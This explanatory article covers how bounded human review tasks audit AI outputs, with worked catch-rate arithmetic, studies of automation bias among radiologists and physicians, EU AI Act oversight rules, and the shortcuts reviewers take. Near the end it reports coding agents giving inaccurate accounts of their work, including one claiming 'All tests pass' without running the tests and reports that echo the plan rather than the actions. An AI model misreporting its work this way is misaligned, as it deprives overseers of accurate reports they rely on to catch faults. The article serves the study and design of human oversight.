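# Bounded human review tasks for auditing AI outputs at scale

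## What is a bounded human review task, and what is it for?

A bounded human review task is a check that a person makes on one piece of an AI system's work, with the piece, the question about it, the evidence and the time all fixed beforehand. These limits are needed because AI systems produce far more text, code and actions than people can read. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as running code or sending messages, can log thousands of steps for a single result. Small, fixed tasks let a limited staff focus on the work most likely to contain faults, and let whoever runs the system count the faults the staff finds.

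Volume is already rising in fields where anyone may submit work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on field and background. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito expresses the resulting limit on review as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can check every output at that depth only while V × L ≤ C. Beyond that point, some outputs go unread or each gets a less thorough reading. The inequality is mostly bookkeeping, and the paper calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis, but it shows that bounding can help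 by reducing both the number of items that reach a person and the time each item takes.

### The four limits

Guidelines for AI use commonly ask that a qualified person check an output before it takes effect, but that instruction doesn't specify what to check or how thoroughly. Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page market report with 200 citations, and an employee receives it with an "approve" button. The employee might check every citation, read only the summary, or glance at the charts. All three would be recorded the same way, as human review.

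In a bounded version of the same check, the item (what the reviewer is given to judge) could be one sentence of the report with its citation. The question is whether the cited source supports the sentence. The evidence is the sentence, the cited passage and the page around it. The reviewer has three minutes, after which they may answer "cannot tell" and pass the item on. At that rate, all 200 sentences would take ten hours. That is probably longer than anyone expected when they wrote "a human reviews the output", so it is useful to know before relying on the review.

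Fixing the question in advance spares the reviewer some sorting. Without a fixed question, someone reading AI-written text must first work out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference, gives an opinion or makes a calculation, because each calls for a different standard. Naito calls this sorting "triage" and counts it as work separate from the judgement and the response that follows. Fixing the evidence determines which faults a reviewer can find. For example, a reviewer who sees only an agent's own summary of its work will not notice an action that the summary leaves out.

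Because a bounded task is limited to a specific question, faults outside that question go undetected. For example, every source in a report may support its sentence while the report's conclusion is still wrong. A narrow judgement is an answer to one specific question about an item. A whole-output judgement is a single verdict on a complete output, such as a report or a code change. A whole-system judgement is a verdict on the AI system's behaviour across all its outputs. Much of the difficulty in designing review lies in getting from narrow judgements to a whole-system judgement.

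In a paper on automated decision-making, the EU's data protection supervisor distinguishes substantive oversight from a symbolic gesture and counts oversight as effective only where it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). We can't tell whether the approve button meets that standard, because nothing specifies what the employee has to do.

### From screen to action

A review task is one step in a longer process. Suppose a company's AI agents change its software all day. An automated check screens every change and flags any that may be faulty. Some flags come from a simple rule, such as flagging any change to the payment code, and some come from a second AI model that reads the change. Others come from a divergence between two things that should agree, such as when the agent reports that all tests passed but the log shows two failures.

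The company has limited hours for review, so it then selects some of the flagged items and, if it is prudent, adds a few unflagged ones. Next it presents each item, deciding what the reviewer sees, in what order, and whether to show the screen's result. Seeing that result could sway the reviewer through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. After the reviewer judges the item, the company combines the verdicts, which might be two people's answers about the same change or thirty narrow answers about its parts. Finally it acts by blocking the change, sending it back or letting it through.

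*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight in general as a loop with similar parts, in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effect. One of its cases is an AI tool that scores head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who notices a wrong score judges whether it endangers the patient, overrides it and corrects the report. The error also feeds a slower loop, in which a clinical safety officer watches the pattern of errors across patients and a committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups. The paper calls these two layers real-time and systemic oversight. It adds a compliance layer, in which a hospital's compliance officer, for example, can order the supplier to retrain the model. A verdict therefore settles what happens to the item and, if someone keeps it, also serves as data about the system.

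### Approval, flags and audits

Review systems differ in what triggers human review and in whether the AI system waits for the reviewer's decision. In some systems, the agent must wait for a person's approval before taking certain actions, such as transferring money or deleting a database. This can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it makes people the bottleneck, and the number of review tasks grows with the agent's activity.

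In flag review, reviewers see only the outputs that the screen has marked, either before or after those outputs take effect. They encounter many more faults per hour this way, but they never see what the screen missed. A random audit selects outputs by chance, whether or not they were flagged. It finds faults slowly when faults are rare, but it is the only one of these arrangements that gives information about outputs nobody suspected. A company can combine the arrangements, for example by requiring approval only for flagged actions and auditing a sample of the rest.

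*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made similar distinctions. Speaking at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, she separated human approval of outputs ("human in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility to intervene ("human on the loop"), and noted that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples. She also included reviews triggered by complaints, which engineers tend to forget. In these, a person examines an output because someone it affected has contested it.

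### Ten thousand outputs

Three rates describe how well such a system works. The fault rate is the share of items that are faulty. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer or automated check marks as faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer or automated check marks as faulty.

In an invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. A screen catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound outputs, or 495. Reviewers therefore receive 585 items.

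| Group | Outputs | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Flagged and sent to reviewers | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

If 90 out of 100 faults reach the reviewers, and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they find 54. Of the 46 faults that remain, 10 never reached a reviewer, and reviewers saw and passed the other 36. The overall catch rate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, which is lower than the rate for either step alone.

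A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, yet about five flags in six are false, because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to one. And the weaker link is the people. A perfect screen would raise the number of faults found from 54 to 60. Better reviewers, who caught 80% of what they saw, would raise it to 72 with the screen as it is. (How sensitive to make the screen is a separate choice, since a more sensitive one also sends people more sound items.)

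An audit has to count false alarms as well as missed faults, because a reviewer who marks every output as faulty catches every fault. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as signal detection, the theory of how observers tell a signal from noise.

At five minutes an item, reading all 10,000 outputs would take 833 hours, while reading only the flagged ones takes 49. That brings the review load, meaning the number, size and pace of the items a reviewer must judge, down to what a small team can handle. If load grows at a yearly rate g and capacity stays fixed, Naito shows that a permanent cut in load by a fraction σ delays the point at which load exceeds capacity by ln(1/(1−σ)) / ln(1+g) years. The screen in the example cuts load by 94%, so the delay is nearly eleven years at 30% annual growth and about four years if output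 doubles every year. The argument assumes that the reviewing institution cannot control what comes in, but a company that runs its own agents can also slow them down.

In practice, nobody knows that 100 outputs are faulty. The company sees only what its reviewers reject, 54 real faults and some false alarms. To measure the reviewers' 60% catch rate, it needs to place known faults, called seeded errors, among the real items. To learn about the ten faults in the unflagged pile, it needs to audit a random sample of that pile. This is slow, because a thousand unflagged outputs would contain about one fault and take 83 hours to read, longer than the whole flagged pile.

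### What the reviewer needs

Langer and colleagues report that a Dagstuhl seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law defined human oversight of AI as a human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to sufficiently mitigate risks. In an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system, the situation and the possible interventions. The third is self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention. The fourth is fitting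 intentions, because someone unwilling to make the effort will not reduce any risk, even if they meet the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues add that the amount of power or knowledge required varies with the context.

These conditions translate fairly directly into decisions about a review task. Epistemic access depends mostly on the evidence the reviewer is shown. Causal power depends on what happens after the verdict, and a reviewer has none if nobody reads the recorded verdicts. The time limit and the length of the shift affect self-control. Intentions depend partly on pay and targets. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement with them. They also warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

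This framework leaves two gaps to fill before a review system works. First, its conditions describe a person's situation, and a reviewer in an excellent situation may still miss 40% of the faults. Gaube and colleagues partly address this by measuring effectiveness as the fall in the likelihood and severity of harm. Second, a bounded task is designed to limit the reviewer's power and knowledge. Someone who judges single sentences cannot tell whether the system that wrote them should be running at all. The framework lets an organisation distribute oversight across several people and layers, but someone else then has to consider the system as a whole.

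### Bainbridge's irony

Self-control is the condition with the longest history of problems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what automation had left for people to do in chemical plants and on flight decks. She wrote that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs are hard for people to do well. Skills fade without use, so an operator who must take over in an emergency, when the plant is behaving strangely, is out of practice at running it even under normal conditions.

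Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper problem is that the plant installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, who must now judge whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," since the operator can at best ask whether the decisions seem acceptable.

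Bounded review solves part of this problem. It replaces open-ended monitoring with separate items that each require an answer, and in the invented example it raises the fault rate among the items reviewed from 1% to 15%, so the reviewer regularly sees faults. Most text and code can also wait a few minutes for review, unlike a runaway chemical reaction. But the screen is still an alarm in the 1983 sense, and if a company never audits the unflagged items, no one will notice when the screen fails. The difficulty of judging a superior decision-maker also remains, at least for questions the reviewer could not have answered alone.

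### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds in those measures or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

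Requiring awareness is a modest demand, because reviewers can know that they tend to defer to a machine and still defer just as much. Article 14 sets no catch rate, minimum time per item or maximum number of items per person.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a bounded review task in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule fixes the item (one match), the question (is this the person?) and the way to combine the verdicts (both must agree), but not the evidence or the time. Separate verification matters because the second checker helps only by catching false matches the first one misses. If each checker catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent,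 the pair catches 84%, but if the same resemblance fools both, the second checker adds little. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at Dagstuhl that Article 14 covers only part of what people mean by oversight, because it concerns oversight by someone who can intervene while the system is in use. On that reading, a random audit weeks later could be informative but would not be enough to satisfy Article 14 on its own.

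As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management, with the rest still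 in development.

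## How much does seeing the AI's answer sway the reviewer?

Researchers measure automation bias by comparing reviewers' accuracy on the same items with and without the AI's answer. They do this separately for items where the AI is right and items where it is wrong, because a single average can rise while reviewers get much worse at catching the AI's errors.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Reviewers then answer the same questions, first on their own and then with the AI's answers visible.

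| Questions | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (90) | 80% correct | 95% correct |
| AI wrong (10) | 80% correct | 50% correct |
| All (100) | 80% correct | 90.5% correct |

Showing reviewers the AI's answer raises their overall accuracy (bottom row) but lowers the catch rate from 80% to 50% (middle row). It raises accuracy by 15 points where the AI is right and lowers it by 30 where the AI is wrong, so overall accuracy improves whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. An AI system can easily be right that often while reviewers still miss half its errors.

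Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something wrong in the AI's output, such as a false claim in a report. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the AI did not mention it, such as a tumour it left unmarked on a scan.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

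| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when suggestion was right | Correct grades when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong.

We can't tell from these figures how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because they compare readings with right and wrong suggestions but include no unaided readings. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have scored 80%, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 60 points and right ones made no difference. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the other 28.

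In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. For example, radiologists who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious, so with a more accurate system they might catch even fewer of the rare errors.

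In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of right and wrong estimates on the same cases. They had ChatGPT write 15 breast-imaging cases as text, then paired each with a right estimate of cancer risk in one version and a wrong one in another. Twenty radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, each saw one randomly assigned version of every case. Wrong estimates cut early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing the next step, such as a biopsy, from 77.3% to 45.3%. On malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

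Advanced residents' results barely changed (90.7% against 89.3%), which looks much better than the results of the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment. But about half the estimates were wrong, each by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents clearly noticed: their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5. They might do worse with an AI system that makes rare and subtle mistakes.

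Two smaller studies include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans both with and without the AI's marks. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This directly measures errors of commission, though each group supplied only 30 readings.

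Taib, Partridge and colleagues also measured omission in *Automation bias in action*. They tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, Sánchez reports. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked less at these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. False AI marks did little damage by comparison. The readers kept good specificity, meaning they still recognised healthy breasts as healthy, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

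Experienced readers in both studies coped fairly well with false marks, but the screening readers were badly misled when the AI marked nothing. A plausible reason is that only a mark gives the reader a particular place to check. Both studies are small, and Taib and colleagues used a test set with an unnaturally high share of errors. Still, the omission result is a reason to worry about showing reviewers a screen's result on unflagged items, because "no problems found" may make them look less carefully.

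### Professionals checking language models

A language model usually gives fluent reasons for its conclusion, and these may be harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such output, run in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critically evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians received the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

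The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of each group consulted it.

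Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in this trial. As Sánchez notes, everyone had received the training, so the trial doesn't show that it is useless. The trial also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

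By contrast, clinicians in one study of working clinics usually did not follow the AI's advice in full. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied a language model built into the patient records of 16 Kenyan facilities. It raised a red alert when a clinician's notes seemed to contain something incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' responses unjustified 72% of the time.

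The Kenyan clinicians made the opposite mistake, relying too little on advice that was mostly sound. I suspect the order of work explains much of the difference, although the trial did not test this. The clinicians had already written something down when the alert appeared, so following it meant changing their own decision. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first has no decision to defend and can simply agree.

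Another randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is weak evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis did not isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for a catch rate.

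### "Bias in the Loop"

The largest of these experiments comes from outside medicine and resembles a bounded review task quite closely. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make on this task. Each worker checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, four with wrong figures and three with right ones.

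The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the rest only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Finally, half the participants could win a small bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no meaningful difference.

Having to supply a correction made people reject fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones, and overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. When the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent, the accuracy difference disappeared but the fall in rejections remained. Beck and colleagues call it a weak tendency, which seems fair.

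The effect may be small, but its direction matters. A requirement that makes people less likely to reject items will lower both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Where sound items far outnumber faulty ones, as they do in most real review, accuracy can rise simply because reviewers reject less, even though more faults get through. A company that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would think the requirement was working.

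Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also wrongly rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so the difference may come from some other trait, such as general carefulness. I would not pick reviewers by questionnaire on this evidence, but a team made up only of people who like the system they review looks like a poor choice.

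The kind of error mattered far more than any of the conditions. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Participants may have missed some of these errors because they deferred to the AI's suggestion and others because the errors were hard to spot. The experiment can't separate these causes because nobody did the task without a suggestion. Difficulty clearly played some part, since only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure on one table where seeing why it was right took specialist knowledge.

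### Worse than the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, to combine results from different tasks.

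| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do in most review. Results varied widely between experiments. In one with fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. In another with photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

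The −0.54 suggests that people relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Someone who copied every AI answer on the hotel reviews would have scored 73%. People working with the AI scored 69% because they overrode its right answers more often than they fixed its wrong ones. In a newer trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors did not defer to it too much overall.

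Review can make results worse. If the reviewer's verdict is final and each question has two possible answers, review helps only when the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 outputs are faulty. A reviewer who reads them all and catches 60% of the faults corrects 60 outputs, so accuracy falls if they also reject more than 60 of the 9,900 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. In the flagged pile, with 90 faulty outputs and 495 sound ones, the same reviewer corrects 54, so accuracy falls only if the false-alarm rate exceeds about 11%. As the AI improves, it becomes harder to raise accuracy by reviewing every output.

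This counts both kinds of mistake equally, as accuracy does, but in oversight they are rarely equally harmful. Rejecting a sound code change means someone has to look at it again, while approving an agent's request to delete the wrong database can do far more damage.

### When deferring is rational

Reviewers who go along with the AI may be acting sensibly if it is usually right. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the reviewer alone is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they disagree on 230, and the AI is right on 190 of those. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible, and who is equally sure of every answer, should therefore always side with the AI. That reviewer would have an accuracy of 95% and a catch rate of zero, and would seem very biased in an experiment that looked only at the AI's wrong answers.

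*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes a similar point: where the AI is more accurate, people can improve just by always following it, which raises the question of why they are involved at all. Some of the evidence above fits this reading. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and experienced readers, who have more reason to trust themselves, deferred less. The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

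In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little way to find out how far to trust the AI. In the three studies with suitable data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Across all the studies, those with feedback tended to show better results for the human–AI pair, but the evidence is tentative and none of the studies assigned feedback at random.

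I think rational deference explains some of the results but not all. In *Bias in the Loop*, getting the first three figures wrong had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. Reviewers who were weighing the AI's record should have become more suspicious, unless they missed the errors or started with very firm beliefs.

A rational reviewer should also defer selectively. In the example above, when the reviewer and the AI disagree on questions that the reviewer gets right 99% of the time working without the AI's answer, the AI is right only about one time in six, so the reviewer should reject its answer. The best policy also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Where the reviewer is right 80% of the time, 40 of the 230 disagreements are real faults, so rejecting is better if a missed fault is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer guarding against serious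 harm should therefore often reject an answer that is probably right.

To separate bias from sensible trust, an experiment would need to record each reviewer's unaided answer to the same items and their confidence in it. It would also need to tell reviewers how accurate the AI is, or let them learn this from feedback, and randomly vary both that accuracy and how serious a miss would be. Rational reviewers would defer more to a more accurate AI, and less when they were confident in their own answer or when a miss would be more serious. Any gap between the reviewers' actual results and the best possible results with the same information would then measure bias, or at least poor judgement about when to trust the AI. None of the experiments above does all of this. A company's own records are even less help, because a reviewer who almost never overrules the AI may be deferring blindly or may be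 working with a very good system.

The size of this effect matters less for designing a review than it might seem, because a reviewer who defers to the AI, even for excellent reasons, just returns the AI's own answer, and the company learns nothing from paying for it. A judgement made before seeing the AI's answer adds separate information, even when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is a well-documented way to outperform both.

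## What shortcuts do reviewers take?

Some reviewers accept the AI's answer outright. Others look at the work but often check something easier than the question they were given, such as whether the tests passed or whether the summary makes sense, and they may believe they have reviewed it. Six of these easier checks appear in research on people reviewing AI output.

| What the reviewer does | What can go unnoticed |
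|---|---|
| Treats a passed test as proof | Faults in anything the tests don't cover |
| Judges whether the plan or process looks reasonable | A wrong result from sensible-looking steps |
| Reads only the summary | Actions the summary leaves out or misreports |
| Skims for anything odd | Faults that look normal |
| Picks easy or enjoyable items | Faults in the other items |
| Redoes the AI's task | Faults in items the reviewer never reaches |

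Shortcuts are sometimes reasonable. Good tests find faults that a reader would miss, and nobody needs to read every line of a throwaway demo. A shortcut becomes a problem when an easier check is recorded as if it answered the harder question.

### What developers do with an agent's code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, using rules of thumb.

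Several reviewers relied on the agent's plan, which they had often drafted with the agent, and assumed that the agent had followed it. "I just look at the plan," one said. Many also read test results instead of code because results are quicker to read. One developer argued that if the tests captured the design completely, nobody would need to look at the code. Even if that is true, someone has to establish that the tests are complete, which is itself a hard review task.

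Other reviewers skimmed function names, lists of changed files and the agent's explanations. One compared the agent's work with the reasons it gave. This can catch an agent that does something other than what it said it would, but it can miss one that misunderstood the task, because its code and reasons may still agree.

Developers also trusted agents more on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to spot faults. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Because that developer read every line, a log of opened files would suggest a thorough review. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched, but this check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

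Developers checked more when more was at stake. One whose code had to fit into a larger system read and approved every line, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could check in full. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

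In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers work instead of asking them about it. Each engineer used an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. They paid close attention while planning, lost interest as the agent produced more text, and at the end checked the spreadsheet but not the code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. The second result is more telling, because a careful reviewer might also forget the number of functions. One engineer looked further, but only because the spreadsheet was visibly wrong.

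Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that AI-written text was accurate. A reader can see a citation at a glance, but checking whether the source supports the sentence takes minutes.

### What a summary leaves out

A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing report sees very little of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing reports with logs of what the agents did in a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

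Omissions aren't a fault in themselves, because any summary has to leave most things out. Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common this is, because the language model they used to compare claims with logs was too lenient. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, whereas a human coder accepted 36%.

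When an agent followed its plan, its report matched the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. This measure is coarse because it compares only sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running. Still, comparing the report with the plan can mislead a reviewer, because the two can agree even when the agent did something else.

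### "Looks Fine to Me"

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used seeded errors to measure how many faults get past reviewers. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to build six short functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two functions, code with a visible defect for two, and code with a silent defect for the other two. Visible defects failed the automatic checks and came with a comment pointing to the problem. Silent defects passed the checks.

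Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One function had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version also ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

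Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
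| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few people took the passed check as proof. Far more did extra checking that was unlikely to expose the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Participants fixed 26 defects in the 40 cases where they tested a specific risk in the requirements, and two in the other 31 cases. Better programmers may be better at both choosing tests and fixing code, so the choice of test may not explain the whole gap. But in most failures, the participant had not yet seen any evidence that could have changed their mind.

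In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a much better indicator of the outcome than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

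A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the correct task restored people's trust. The second figure comes from just six people, though. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, their fix rate should have returned to the 39% that participants achieved before seeing a visible failure, but it fell to 9%, so chance probably explains some of the drop.

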